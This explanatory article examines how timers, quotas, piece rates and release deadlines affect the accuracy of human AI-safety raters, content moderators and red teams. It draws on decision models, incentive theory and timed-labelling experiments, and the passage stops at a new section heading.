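# Throughput pressure and the quality of human safety evaluation

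## How people evaluate AI safety, and what sets their pace

Human safety evaluation means judging whether an AI system's output, or material that people post online, could cause harm. AI developers and online platforms rely on large numbers of human evaluators, many employed through contractors, and often control how fast they work. Throughput pressure is any rule or incentive that pushes an evaluator to finish more items per hour.

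A rater might open a 500-word chatbot answer about combining two medicines. The rater must read it, check its factual claims, decide whether it breaks a rule in the developer's policy, and score how serious the harm would be. At an ordinary reading speed of about 240 words a minute, reading alone takes about two minutes. If the task closes after five minutes, the rater has about three left for everything else, and checking a single doubtful claim about dosage can take all of that time.

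Raters differ considerably in how long they need to judge an item. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), annotators compared pairs of stories, each roughly 500 words long, on six dimensions. The median time per pair ranged from 108 seconds for the fastest annotator to 418 for the slowest, even though they had no facts such as dosages to look up. The guidelines in *Can Safety Emerge from Weak Supervision?* (2026) prioritized quality over speed and allowed for two to five minutes per item. A time limit that suits one competent rater may therefore be too short for another.

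### The three kinds of work

In labelling and rating tasks, evaluators mark outputs as safe or harmful, pick the better of two answers, or give a severity rating, which scores how harmful an output is. According to Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, developers use these judgements to train reward models, which learn to predict what people prefer and then guide a chatbot's training. Developers also use them to build classifiers that filter unsafe content, to score models on benchmarks and to help decide whether to deploy a system. Around 1,000 well-chosen examples can be enough to adapt a model to a specialised task, so a fairly small number of bad labels may matter.

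Automated judges now do much of the scoring, but researchers still check their scores against human ratings. For *Dialectics of Alignment* (2026), three of the researchers relabelled 152 responses, half of which an automated judge had called safe and half unsafe. They marked about 11% of the "unsafe" half as safe, and concluded that the judge is stricter than humans. That conclusion assumes that the humans were right. These three worked at their own pace, but hurried raters who overlooked hidden dangers would also have marked some "unsafe" responses as safe, which would have suggested the same conclusion.

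Content moderators review posts, images and videos on a platform and remove those that break its rules. Their decisions also affect AI systems indirectly. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a 2025 study of American data workers by the union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, points out that much of the social media text in language models' training data has already been moderated.

Red teaming means deliberately trying to make an AI system produce harmful behaviour in order to record and fix the flaw. Red teamers must invent their attacks rather than work through a queue of ready-made items. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) examined six exercises, in which the red teams were handpicked experts, crowds recruited online or at live events, or language models prompted or fine-tuned to red-team themselves. Developers now combine human and automated testing.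 For its GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI used human experts and external testers alongside more than 700,000 GPU hours of automated search for jailbreaks, which are prompts that defeat a model's safeguards.

A red team's findings also shape later evaluations. OpenAI tested its later model GPT-6 Astra against jailbreaks from previous testing periods. In *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) argue from interviews with 22 practitioners that red-teaming datasets determine which harms later evaluations cover and which safeguards follow. An attack that nobody had time to try will therefore also be missing from the next round of tests.

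### What sets the pace

A timer limits the time allowed for one task, and either software or a manager may enforce it. Under the strictest timers, workers lose the task when the time runs out. In *digital boss* (2026), a personal account of AI-training work, Brad Salomons describes tools that timed out and gave the task to someone else. A former worker on the Outlier platform told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that an expired task paid nothing, however much work had gone into it. Workers who need the money therefore have a strong reason to submit a doubtful judgement for the full fee just before the task expires, since they would earn nothing if they were still checking when time ran out.

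With estimated task times, the employer publishes an average time for each type of task. In the same survey, 69% of the 160 workers had to meet such estimates. The software may let a rater keep working past the estimate, but the extra time is unpaid. One worker for the contractor Telus described being paid for five minutes to review YouTube videos, some as long as three hours. At $14 an hour, a rate that other Telus workers reported, five minutes of work pays $1.17, so a rater who spends ten minutes checking carefully earns $7 an hour.

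A quota is a required number of finished items per hour, shift or week. It limits the average time per item, which leaves some room to shift time between items. Suppose a moderator must clear 96 items in eight hours, or one every five minutes. If 80 of them are easy and take three minutes each, the remaining 16 can have fifteen minutes each, which a five-minute timer on each item would prevent.

This freedom helps less than one would expect from the arithmetic, because the moderator has to recognise which items need the extra time. Unlike blatant harm, subtle harm becomes visible only after careful reading, checking or use of context, so at first it looks like the harmless items that a sensible moderator clears in three minutes.

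Pay per item sets no time limit, but workers who finish faster earn more per hour. *Personalization and Evaluation of Conversational Information Access* (2026) reports paying crowdworkers £6 for a batch of 20 dialogues that took around 40 minutes. Someone who finished in 20 minutes would have doubled their hourly earnings from £9 to £18. Clients also misjudge how long tasks take, as The Nation notes, and when they pay per task they don't see the mistake.

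Some research teams pay annotators by the hour to keep them from rushing. *MMVU* (2025), a test of how well models understand video, paid mainly for time but added $2 per completed annotation to a base of $6 an hour, so annotators still had some incentive to rush. *When Reviews Disagree* (2026) paid for time alone and capped the working day at six hours. Neither team tested whether its scheme improved the labels.

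Release deadlines fix a whole team's time budget, the total time that a red teamer or team has for an exercise or for one target behaviour. If testing overruns and the launch date cannot move, the team has to cut testing back, and an individual tester may notice only a shorter list of things to try. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) instead proposes a legal minimum for the time budget. A developer would have to test a new model for ten days at first, possibly rising to 90, before using it internally. The proposal does not measure the current effects of short deadlines.

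### Hits, misses and false alarms

A safety judgement can go wrong in two ways, with very different consequences. The table shows invented results for a rater who has reviewed 100 items, ten of them harmful. The share of harmful items in a queue is its prevalence, here 10%.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 4 (hits) | 6 (misses) | 10 |
| Harmless | 2 (false alarms) | 88 (correct passes) | 90 |
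| Total | 6 | 94 | 100 |

The rater judged 92 items correctly, so overall accuracy is 92%, which sounds respectable. Six of the ten harmful items nevertheless got through. Someone who passed everything unread would score 90%. So would a second rater who caught eight of the ten harmful items and wrongly flagged eight harmless ones. By accuracy the second rater is the worse of the two, despite having found twice as much harm. (That rater may be better at telling harmful from harmless items, or merely readier to flag; the theory of such judgements separates the two as sensitivity and criterion.)

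Accuracy targets are a weaker check on missed harm when harm is rarer. A worker for the contractor GlobalLogic told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that managers expected 97% accuracy from people rating AI responses. If the task were to flag harmful items and only three in a hundred were harmful, a rater could meet that target by flagging nothing.

Even the hit rate, four out of ten here, can mislead. If four of the harmful items were blatant and six subtle, the rater may have caught only the four blatant ones or a mix of both kinds, and the table would be the same.

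Red teaming does not fit the table because nobody knows how many flaws a model has. Testers can list the flaws they find but can't count the ones they miss, so a short list may mean that the model is safe or that they didn't search for long.

### How organisations check quality

Counting misses requires knowing the right answers, so many organisations add seeded items, which have known answers, to the ordinary queue without marking them. This method can only reveal the kinds of error that the seeded items invite. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025), a study of harm ratings for AI-generated images, included five attention checks that raters were expected to mark "Not at all harmful". Such checks can expose a person who clicks at random, but a rater who called every image harmless would pass them all. The team also looked for suspiciously short working times, which is sensible but does not count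 misses either.

Seeded items that are harmful but obvious have the same problem. Researchers who spoke to Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) for *Data Annotation as Measurement* warned that reference labels will systematically fail to catch errors if they don't represent the underlying concept. If every planted threat contains the word "kill", a perfect score doesn't show whether an evaluator can recognize veiled threats.

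Agreement between raters is easier to measure than accuracy because it doesn't require correct answers. The usual statistic is Cohen's kappa, κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ), where pₒ is the share of items on which two raters agree and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If two raters both produce the table above, with the same four hits, six misses and two false alarms, their kappa is 1 even though both missed most of the harmful items.

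Raters on one project usually share the same timer, so time pressure can push them all toward the same shortcut. If they all scan for alarming words, they will pass the same dangerous answers that don't contain any, and their agreement may even rise. Annotation teams told Harvey and colleagues about such shortcuts, including annotators who chose sentiment labels based on keywords instead of reading carefully. Harvey and colleagues also cite evidence that managers often treat disagreement as error and refuse to pay the annotators concerned. Under such management, a rater who takes the time to find a subtle harm that the others missed looks unreliable.

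Combining several people's judgements of the same item, known as aggregation, fails for the same reason. Suppose each of three raters misses 20% of harmful items. If their misses are independent, a majority vote misses only about 10%. If all three miss the same items because they skip the same check, the vote still misses 20%.

*Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (2026) compared two panels of annotators that were each consistent but differed widely from each other. Their average ratings had reliabilities of 0.79 and 0.83 out of a possible 1. An automated judge looked strongly validated against one panel, but its scores were uncorrelated with the other panel's ratings. The comparison does not establish which panel was right, and the panels' internal consistency cannot show this either.

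Low agreement is no easier to interpret. When Jafari and colleagues had three psychiatrists rate 360 chatbot answers about mental health, reliability ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, below the customary minimum of 0.40, and was lowest for suicide and self-harm. Using interviews, the researchers traced the disagreements to incompatible clinical philosophies. Agreement can also be lower when harms are subtle. In *Does Unification Come at a Cost?* (2026), annotators with backgrounds in AI safety reached a kappa of 0.63 on malicious image edits, where the harmful change can be small or local, and 0.85 on harms that depend on context. A drop in agreement after a firm shortens its timers would therefore need further investigation before anyone attributed it to haste.

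Expert audit, in which a specialist judges a sample again, can expose an error that all the raters share, provided the specialist has more time than they had. To find misses, the specialist has to recheck items that the raters passed, because rechecking flagged items uncovers only false alarms. This is slow. An auditor who draws ten of the 94 passed items in the table has about an even chance of seeing none of the six misses. Cost limits the sample further. Harvey and colleagues found that most teams' manual reviews are informal and unpublished.

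Appeals, like audits of flagged items, reveal false alarms but not missed harms. Users have reason to appeal when a moderator removes their post, but not when a harmful post of theirs stays up. A platform that judged its moderators by successful appeals would therefore reward them for flagging less.

These gaps limit what evidence can answer the three questions about throughput pressure. The first is how much evaluators find, such as the number of harmful items a rater catches in a fixed queue or the number of distinct flaws a red team uncovers. The second is how severely they rate what they find, since a hurried rater may correctly flag a dangerous answer but still score it as minor. The third is whether haste causes more misses of subtle harm than of blatant harm. Answering the third question requires separate hit rates for subtle and blatant harm, with and without throughput pressure,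 on items whose status someone established without time pressure.

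## What theory predicts when a judge has less time

Psychologists often model a decision between two options, such as harmful or harmless, as a running total of noisy evidence. For a rater, the evidence might be an odd phrase, a half-remembered fact about a drug or a reassuring disclaimer. In the drift-diffusion model, the best-known model of this kind, the total starts at zero and moves toward the right answer at an average rate v, called the drift rate, while random error of size s pushes it up and down. The drift rate is high for blatant harm, because nearly everything the rater notices points to the same answer, and low for subtle harm.

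Suppose a timer stops the rater at time T, and the rater answers according to whether the total is above or below zero. By then the evidence has grown to vT on average, while the noise has grown only to s√T, because random errors partly cancel out. Bogacz, Brown and colleagues (2006), in *The Physics of Optimal Decision Making*, give the probability of a right answer as

Φ(v√T / s),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. The table sets s at 1 and cuts T from 4 to 1, in arbitrary units of time.

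| Harm | v | Right at T = 4 | Right at T = 1 | Loss in points | Errors multiply by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blatant | 2 | 99.997% | 97.7% | 2.3 | about 700 |
| Subtle | 0.5 | 84.1% | 69.1% | 15.0 | 1.9 |

Whether subtle harm suffers more depends on which of the last two columns one reads. In percentage points it loses more than six times as much as blatant harm. In ratios the order reverses, because raters with plenty of time almost never miss blatant harm, and even a few misses are a huge multiple of almost none. For safety the points usually matter more. Out of 10,000 harmful items of each kind, the shorter timer lets through about 1,500 more subtle ones and about 230 more blatant ones. (In a queue with seven times as much blatant harm as subtle, most of the extra misses would be blatant.)

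The loss in accuracy grows as harm gets subtler, peaks at about 16 percentage points when v is near 0.7, and then shrinks. At v = 0.1, accuracy falls only from 57.9% to 54.0%, because the rater was already close to guessing. A study that used only extremely subtle items could therefore find almost no effect of time pressure and reveal little about moderately subtle ones.

Judges gather no evidence during part of their working time. Bogacz and colleagues separate decision time from the time taken by perception and movement, and in safety work basic reading arguably counts as non-decision time too. If reading takes two minutes, cutting the timer by 40%, from five minutes to three, cuts judging time by two-thirds, from three minutes to one.

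More time also can't correct evidence that points the wrong way. A dangerous answer may be polite, well organised and full of sensible warnings, so that it seems safer the longer a rater without specialist knowledge looks at it. Bogacz and colleagues allow for this by letting the drift rate vary from item to item. If the drift rate averages 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.5, it is negative for 16% of items, and the error rate never falls below that however long the rater takes. The same cut from T = 4 to T = 1 then raises the error rate by about 9 percentage points instead of 15, so time pressure does less damage where raters lacked the knowledge to use the time.

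### When judges choose when to stop

Raters without a timer tend to stop once they feel sure enough. The model represents this with two bounds, +a and −a. The rater keeps collecting evidence until the total reaches one of them and then gives the matching answer. Accuracy is then

1 / (1 + exp(−2av/s²)),

and the average decision time is (a/v) × tanh(av/s²), where tanh is a function that levels off at 1.

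With s = 1 and a = 2, the rater judges 99.97% of blatant items correctly, taking 1.0 units of time on average, and 88.1% of subtle items correctly, taking 3.0. The rater spends longer on subtle items without planning to, because the evidence about them builds up slowly. This makes it easier for a moderator with a quota to work out which items deserve more time, but only for items that leave the moderator unsure. When a dangerous answer looks reassuring, the evidence can reach the wrong bound quickly.

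A uniform time per item removes this advantage. If half the items are blatant and half subtle, the rater above spends an average of 2.0 units per item. Giving every item exactly 2.0 units would take the same total time, but accuracy on subtle items would fall from 88% to 76%. Real timers usually let raters submit early, so they mainly affect slow judgements. In this example, a limit of 2.0 units would interrupt about 59% of judgements on subtle items and 5% of those on blatant ones.

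Under a quota, a rater can instead save time by settling for less certainty. Halving the bound to a = 1 cuts the average time per item by about two-thirds. Accuracy falls from 99.97% to 98.2% on blatant items and from 88.1% to 73.1% on subtle ones. Again, accuracy drops by more percentage points on subtle items, but the error rate grows by a larger factor on blatant ones.

People seem to lower their bounds when asked to hurry. O'Leary, Omori-Hoffe and colleagues (2025), in *A drift–diffusion decomposition of conditions that influence shallow ("good enough") processing*, played students and university staff sentences such as "The eagle that the rabbit attacked was large" and then asked whether a statement about who attacked whom was true. Listeners sometimes answered as if the eagle had attacked the rabbit, which is the more plausible meaning. Telling them to be fast more than halved their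 response times and made such mistakes more common. In the model that best fitted the data, the instructions lowered the bound, while an implausible meaning lowered the drift rate. A hurried judge could similarly miss that a chatbot has swapped the doses of two medicines in an otherwise sensible sentence, although these participants heard only single sentences and had no safety policy to apply.

The same experiments show how the choice of scale can hide an effect. O'Leary and colleagues tested whether speed instructions hurt performance more on implausible sentences than on plausible ones, and found no significant difference in either of two experiments. But their test compared changes in the odds of a correct answer, so it would treat a drop in accuracy from 95% to 90.5% as equal to a drop from 70% to 54%, because both halve the odds.

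These calculations hold the drift rate fixed, so they may overestimate the accuracy of hurried work. *The samplr package* (2026) cites an analysis in which the speed-accuracy tradeoff came mainly from the bound but also, to a smaller extent, from the drift rate and the time outside the decision. A rater who skims probably learns less per minute, in addition to having fewer minutes.

The difference between imposed and chosen times also makes work logs harder to interpret. In an experiment described in *Bayesian Confidence in Optimal Decisions*, wrong answers were faster than right ones when the experimenters fixed the viewing time, but slower when participants chose when to stop. One likely reason is that hard items take longer and still go wrong more often. The pattern can reverse when comparing people. In *Individual differences in speed–accuracy trade-off influence social decision-making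 in dyads* (2025), participants who took longer on average were also more accurate (a correlation of 0.57). A log in which slow judgements are often wrong therefore doesn't justify a shorter timer, and a timer that suits the average rater will mostly cut short the careful ones.

Some alignment researchers want to use response times to get more information from preference labels. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) shows that combining choices with response times can recover the average preference of a mixed pool of labellers, which choices alone cannot do. The method assumes that all labellers share one bound, but the paper notes that caution may vary between annotators and over time. Throughput pressure that affects some labellers more than others would break this assumption.

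### Lost sensitivity can look like leniency

So far the rater has had no leaning toward either answer. Signal detection theory measures the leaning separately. Let H be the hit rate and F the false-alarm rate, the share of harmless items that the rater flags. The function z, the inverse of Φ, converts each rate into standard deviations: z(0.84) is about 1, z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.16) is about −1. Sensitivity and criterion are then

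d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)].

The criterion is zero for a rater with no bias toward either answer and positive for one who wants extra evidence before flagging. The formulas also apply to the accumulation model. If harmless items lower the total as fast as subtly harmful items raise it, the subtle items in the first table correspond to a d′ of 2 at T = 4 and 1 at T = 1.

| Rater | d′ | c | Hits per 100 harmful items | False alarms per 100 harmless items |
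|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unhurried | 2 | 0 | 84 | 16 |
| Lower sensitivity only | 1 | 0 | 69 | 31 |
| Higher criterion only | 2 | 1 | 50 | 2 |
| Both | 1 | 0.5 | 50 | 16 |

Suppose a firm shortens its timers and its raters move from the top row to the bottom one. Out of 200 items, half of them harmful, they now flag 66 instead of 100, with no increase in false alarms. A manager could easily conclude that they have become lenient and tell them to flag more readily. If the raters comply until c is back to zero, false alarms almost double and hits recover only to 69, still 15 fewer than before, because the raters lack the evidence that the extra time gave them.

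Hit rates alone would not distinguish a rater with a higher criterion from one who has also lost sensitivity. In *Beyond detection rate*, a paper on why people detect fewer targets as a long watch goes on, Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) point out that a loss of sensitivity raises false alarms while a higher criterion lowers them. They add that this comparison fails if false alarms start close to zero, because they then have no room to fall. A moderation team that flags only the clearest violations could have this problem.

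Hurry might raise the criterion because a rater who has found nothing wrong when time runs out passes the item. It might also do so because a rater with weaker evidence should rely more on whichever answer is safer for them. *Affective Bias Through the Lens of Signal Detection Theory* (Locke and Robinson, 2021) gives the criterion that earns a judge the most as ln β / d′, where β depends on how common each kind of item is and on the rewards and penalties for each outcome. Suppose harmful and harmless items are equally common, but a wrongful flag is penalized three times as heavily as a miss. Then β is 3, and the best criterion is 0.55 when d′ is 2 but 1.10 when d′ is 1. If d′ fell from 2 to 1, a rater who adjusted perfectly would go from 67% hits to 27%, while false alarms would barely change, from 6% to 5.5%. Low prevalence of harmful items, like a penalty for false alarms, makes passing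 the safer answer.

The criterion does not always move, however. Sultan, Tump and colleagues (2022), in *Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias*, asked 760 Americans to judge whether news headlines were true, about half of them with a six-second limit. Accuracy was 69.6% with the limit and 72.7% without it. Sensitivity was lower with the limit, but participants' mild tendency to call headlines false did not credibly change. This fits the theory fairly well, because true and false headlines were equally common and each correct answer earned five pence, so participants had no financial reason to lean further in either direction. A moderator who gets into trouble mainly for wrongful removals has a reason to lean further towards leaving content up.

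A shift in the criterion that all raters share is harder for AI developers to correct than random mistakes. Collecting more labels averages out random errors, but neither more labels nor a majority vote removes a shared bias. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises the possibility that annotation conditions systematically distort preference labels by changing raters' state, and that the distortion persists through the reward model into later training.

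### Claims that nobody checks

Both models treat an item as one thing to weigh up. A long chatbot answer is more like a list of claims, and a rater who runs out of time may have judged some of them perfectly well and never looked at the rest. If the answer contains n claims, exactly one of them harmful, and the timer leaves time to check k of them at random, the harmful claim goes unchecked with probability

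1 − k/n.

If one of an answer's ten claims is harmful and the rater has time to check six, the chance of missing it is 40%. Halving the checking time raises that to 70%. Each extra minute lowers the chance by the same amount until the rater has checked everything, after which more time doesn't help. A rater is less likely to miss every harmful claim when an answer contains several. With two among the ten and time for three checks, the chance of missing both is 47%. If an answer is so blatantly harmful that almost every sentence is alarming, the rater can recognize it after a single check.

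Raters rarely check claims at random. A rater who works from the top and runs out of time will miss a harmful claim near the end. One who is good at picking out doubtful claims will do much better than the formula predicts. If the harmful claim is among the three most suspicious-looking claims in 80% of answers, checking those three leaves it unchecked only 20% of the time. But subtle harm is, almost by definition, less likely to look suspicious.

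If a rater scores an answer's severity by the worst thing found in it, checking fewer claims usually lowers the score, because the rater may leave the worst claim unchecked. The exception is when a claim looks terrible but is actually harmless, since a rater without time to check it would score the answer too severely.

Search experiments give the coverage model some support. El Iskandarani and Riggs (2026), in *Time pressure and reward value's influence on visual search performance and behavior*, asked people to find named objects in a virtual living room, and a three-second limit lowered accuracy by about 11 percentage points. Among successful searches that took less than three seconds, those with the limit were no faster than those without it. El Iskandarani and Riggs suggest that the limit mainly kept people from recovering after starting in the wrong part of the room. They also describe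 earlier work on X-ray screening in which hurried screeners sampled the image more sparsely but still recognised the target once they looked at it. Studies that used letters or shapes gave more mixed results, and finding an object in a room is much simpler than deciding which medical claim to look up.

A red team also has a coverage problem, but nobody knows n, the total number of flaws, so the team has to judge its progress from a discovery curve, which plots flaws found against time spent.

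### Effort follows what the employer counts

Raters also decide how hard to look, and their pay influences that decision. Even paying only for correct answers can encourage haste, since the only penalty for missing a danger is not being paid for that task. Suppose each subtle item in the example with two bounds takes an extra unit of time to load. A rater with the higher bound gets 88% right but finishes few items. Halving the bound lowers accuracy to 73% but yields about 75% more correct answers per hour.

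Most employers can't pay raters for correct answers because they don't know which answers are correct. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, a classic paper in the economics of incentives, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) consider a worker whose job has several parts, some of them hard to measure. The worker's attention is limited, so rewarding the measured parts draws it away from the rest. One of their examples is a factory that pays by the piece and gets more output of lower quality. For a rater, the number of finished items is measured, while rereading, looking up doses and considering whether an innocent-looking question has a second meaning are not.

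They also work out how large the reward for the measured part should be. Its best level has the same sign as

B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂/C₂₂),

where B₁ and B₂ are the values to the employer of a little more measured and unmeasured effort, and C₁₂/C₂₂ is the amount of unmeasured effort that the worker gives up for each extra unit of measured effort. Say that effort spent on finishing items is worth 1 and the same effort spent on checking is worth 3. If each extra unit of finishing displaces 0.2 units of checking, the result is 0.4 and a modest piece rate makes sense. If it displaces 0.5 units, the result is −0.5 and the employer would do better to pay nothing extra for speed.

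Holmstrom and Milgrom reach a stronger result for work whose unmeasured part is essential. They use it to explain why home remodelling contracts seldom reward finishing on time, although delays are common and disruptive. In their model, the contractor divides effort between punctuality and unmeasured qualities such as attention to detail, and a job done with no attention to detail is worthless. Under a fixed wage, the contractor doesn't mind how the effort is divided and will follow the client's wishes. If there is any bonus for punctuality, the contractor puts all the effort into finishing on time. A fixed wage is therefore best, even for a contractor who doesn't mind financial risk.

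The result is so stark because the model treats the two kinds of effort as perfect substitutes and gives the contractor no pride in the work that would outweigh a small bonus. Actual raters are less calculating, and some will look up a dose no matter how much time or pay they lose. The model also assumes that people on a fixed wage will do a reasonable amount of work unprompted, which an employer of thousands of anonymous crowdworkers may doubt. Quotas also differ from piece rates, since a worker who has met the quota may gain nothing by going faster. Raters should still have a strong incentive to finish items wherever they lose their jobs for being slow.

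Monitoring quality weakens that pull, and Holmstrom and Milgrom observe that manufacturers who pay by the piece often watch quality closely. Two recent papers apply this kind of economics to data annotation. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) treats the quality of an annotator's work as a hidden choice, which the company can assess with the help of experts or by testing the annotator's consistency. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) uses seeded items and examines which contract would lead self-interested annotators to choose careful work. The multitask argument suggests, however, that if the seeded items contain only blatant harm, a rater under pressure has good reason to look for that and skip the slow checks that would reveal anything else. A red team paid per flaw would likewise earn more by filing ten variants of a known jailbreak than by spending the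 day looking for a new one.

### When less time should cost nothing

The theory predicts that a shorter timer does little or no harm on very easy items and on items the rater cannot judge at all. At a drift rate of 4, twice that of the blatant items above, cutting T from 4 to 1 leaves accuracy at 99.997%. *Speed accuracy trade-off under response deadlines* (2014) describes the strategy that earns the most reward per hour, which is to decide quickly when the evidence is very clear or when there is no usable evidence, and to spend the most time on items in between. If a rater has no way of telling whether a chemical procedure is dangerous, a longer timer will not help, and the item should go to a chemist.

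A time limit also has to be shorter than raters would otherwise take if it is to affect their judgements. Sultan and colleagues chose six seconds because participants in a pilot study had taken a median of 6.9. A limit of one minute would have affected only about 2% of judgements in their untimed group. In the coverage model, the loss disappears once the rater has time for all n claims. Raters' natural speeds differ so much that the same limit can constrain only some of them, and an average over the whole team would understate its effect on the slower ones.

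Good shortcuts can also make up for lost time. Sultan and colleagues mention "fast and frugal" rules of thumb, which use only the most informative cues and can be accurate with little information. In the accumulation model, a shortcut would have to double the drift rate to make up for having a quarter of the time. That may be realistic for a moderator who can immediately spot an extremist group's current slogans. It is much less realistic for a judge checking a plausible answer with one wrong dose, because no cue separates the dangerous version from the safe one until somebody looks up the dose.

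## Experiments that put labelling and content judgements on a timer

Researchers can test these predictions by giving similar people the same items but different amounts of time. In most of these experiments, participants did everyday labelling, such as sorting photographs or judging news headlines, without a safety policy to apply. The results apply to safety work only to the extent that the tasks resemble it. Some experiments found that people could work many times faster with little loss of quality, and a firm that wants short timers could fairly cite them.

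### Images at ten per second

Krishna, Hata and colleagues (2016) achieved the largest speed-up in *Embracing Error to Enable Rapid Crowdsourcing*. They showed online workers a stream of images, each for a tenth of a second, and asked them to press the space bar whenever they saw, for example, a dog. In a calibration test, workers pressed the key an average of 378 milliseconds after the target appeared, by which time three more images had come up. But the delay varied little, so software could narrow each press down to a few candidate images. Each worker saw the images in a different random order, so the candidates from five workers usually had only the right image in common.

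Usually, three workers label each image at their own pace and the majority decides. Krishna and colleagues compared this method with the stream on 10,000 images, with 500 examples of each target. Both had a precision of 97%, meaning that 97% of the images they flagged showed the target. The stream took half a second of work per image, compared with 5.1 seconds for the usual method.

Speed lowered the hit rate from 96% to 81% across the three kinds of image. Hit rates also fell when workers watched streams of text.

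| Target | Usual time per item | Time in the stream | Hit rate at own pace | Hit rate in the stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs | 1.5 s | 0.1 s | 99% | 94% |
| People riding motorcycles | 1.7 s | 0.1 s | 99% | 83% |
| People eating breakfast | 1.9 s | 0.1 s | 89% | 74% |
| Positive tweets | 4.3 s | 0.25 s | 97% | 84% |
| Synonyms of a given word | 6.2 s | 0.6 s | 94% | 86% |
| Articles on a given topic | 14.3 s | 2 s | 94% | 81% |

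On average, the stream method missed about 95 of every 500 target images, compared with 20 for the usual method. Krishna and colleagues point out that someone collecting pictures of dogs can accept these misses because there are always more unlabelled pictures to search. But a safety team cannot make up for missing one set of poisoning instructions by finding another.

The equal precision is also less surprising because the researchers chose speeds that preserved it. They shortened the display time in each stream until precision began to suffer. For images, the software also combined the key presses with a classifier's estimate of what each image showed, and hurried people would probably have done worse without that help.

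The hit rate fell by 5 percentage points for dogs and by 15 or 16 for the two harder image targets. This fits the accumulation model, in which the loss grows as the evidence gets weaker and then levels off. Unusual examples seem to have suffered most, since 72% of the missed images were atypical of their category. A collection built this way, the researchers warn, would contain plenty of labradors and few otterhounds. (To work out separate hit rates for typical and atypical images, one would also need to know how many of the targets were atypical in the first place.)

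Workers rated their workload at 62 for the stream and 59 for ordinary labelling, which was not a significant difference. The instructions had told them that nobody expected them to catch everything, so the result may not apply to raters who lose their fee when a timer runs out.

Lim, Larson and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Fair Pay and Equal Work*, tested gentler limits. After some training, 30 people identified the breed of the dog in each of 250 photographs. Each photograph disappeared after 0.1, 1 or 2.5 seconds, depending on the group, but participants could take as long as they liked to answer. Counting two very similar terriers as one breed, average accuracy was 88% at 0.1 seconds, 98% at 1 second and 96% at 2.5 seconds. The slight drop at 2.5 seconds may be chance, since each group had only ten people. Lim and colleagues suggest boredom, because participants had to wait for the photograph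 to disappear before answering, and four people in the 2.5-second group complained that it was too slow.

The study had no untimed group. Lim and colleagues instead compared their results with an earlier untimed study and found no significant difference at one second. The comparison is weak because participants in the earlier study sorted low-resolution pictures into broad categories such as frogs and trucks. Lim and colleagues also noticed that those participants had usually spent longer on the pictures they got wrong, and inferred that cutting such judgements short would do little harm. That doesn't follow, because hard pictures can take longer and produce more errors even when the extra time helps.

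Their photographs do allow a rough comparison of easy and hard items. Cutting the viewing time from 1 second to 0.1 seconds lowered accuracy by about 10 percentage points overall, but by 26 points, from 95% to 69%, on the 16 photographs in which the dog was small.

Voting recovered most of the lost accuracy. When the researchers sampled three people from the 0.1-second group and kept only labels with a strong majority, those labels were 99.6% correct. However, only 161 of the 250 photographs reached that majority, compared with 212 at one second, so voting worked partly by excluding the photographs that people found difficult. Lim and colleagues recommend showing those again with a longer limit or to more people. This would be sensible in safety work too, because a firm that discarded every item on which its hurried raters disagreed would lose much of the subtly harmful content.

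### Time limits that seemed to improve judgement

Maddalena, Basaldella and colleagues (2016), in *Crowdsourcing Relevance Assessments*, reported that time limits could improve judgements of text. They asked online workers to rate, on a four-level scale, how relevant a document was to a search topic such as carbon monoxide poisoning, and used Cohen's kappa to measure the workers' agreement with labels from earlier assessors. Agreement was highest when workers had 25 to 30 seconds per document.

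Maddalena's doctoral thesis, *Crowdsourcing Relevance*, covers the same four experiments in more detail and gives the figures behind this result. In the first experiment, which had no time limit, the median judgement took 13 seconds and about 80% took less than 35, so a 30-second limit would not have affected most judgements. Agreement was best for judgements that took roughly 5 to 25 seconds. Maddalena suggests that people who took longer than 30 seconds were probably doing something else at the same time. If so, a limit may help by discouraging distraction, without making anyone think faster.

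The second experiment gave each worker two documents at each time limit, starting at 30 seconds and falling to 15, 7 and then 3. American workers' agreement with the four-level labels was 0.43, 0.52, 0.51 and 0.39, in that order. The low figure at 30 seconds probably reflects inexperience, since those documents always came first. Indian workers' agreement had already fallen from 0.43 at 15 seconds to 0.36 at 7.

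The third experiment reused the documents from the first to allow a fairer comparison with unlimited time. Workers had either 15 or 30 seconds and could answer early. With the 15-second limit, agreement with the four-level labels was 0.49 for Americans and 0.50 for Indians, compared with 0.50 and 0.47 without a limit. Maddalena reports a larger gain against a second set of labels, which marked documents only as relevant or not, comparing agreement of 0.38 and 0.35 under the limit with 0.28 and 0.24 without one. But a table in the thesis gives 0.34 and 0.36 for untimed majority votes, and if those are the right comparison, the gain nearly disappears. The safest reading is that a limit slightly above the usual working time did not make the judgements worse.

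The fourth experiment used a different method and produced the best results. Workers had to keep the document open for the whole allotted time. Agreement for Americans reached 0.61 when that time was 30 seconds, more than twice the median time workers had chosen for themselves. The 30-second requirement made most workers slow down, so its success gives little support for hurrying them.

Rahbariasl (2018), in *The Effects of Time Constraints and Document Excerpts on Relevance Assessing Behavior*, likewise found that time limits sped up relevance judgements without significantly changing their quality. Assessors in that study also did at least as well with a paragraph-long excerpt as with the full document. Assessors can often judge relevance from a small part of a text, and many different parts would do. But if a long medical answer contains one wrong dose, an excerpt helps only if it includes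 that dose. Even in relevance work, Maddalena found the poorest judgements on technical topics, namely carbon monoxide poisoning and eye damage from ultraviolet light, and suggests that time limits may suit general topics better.

### Can five fast raters replace one slow one?

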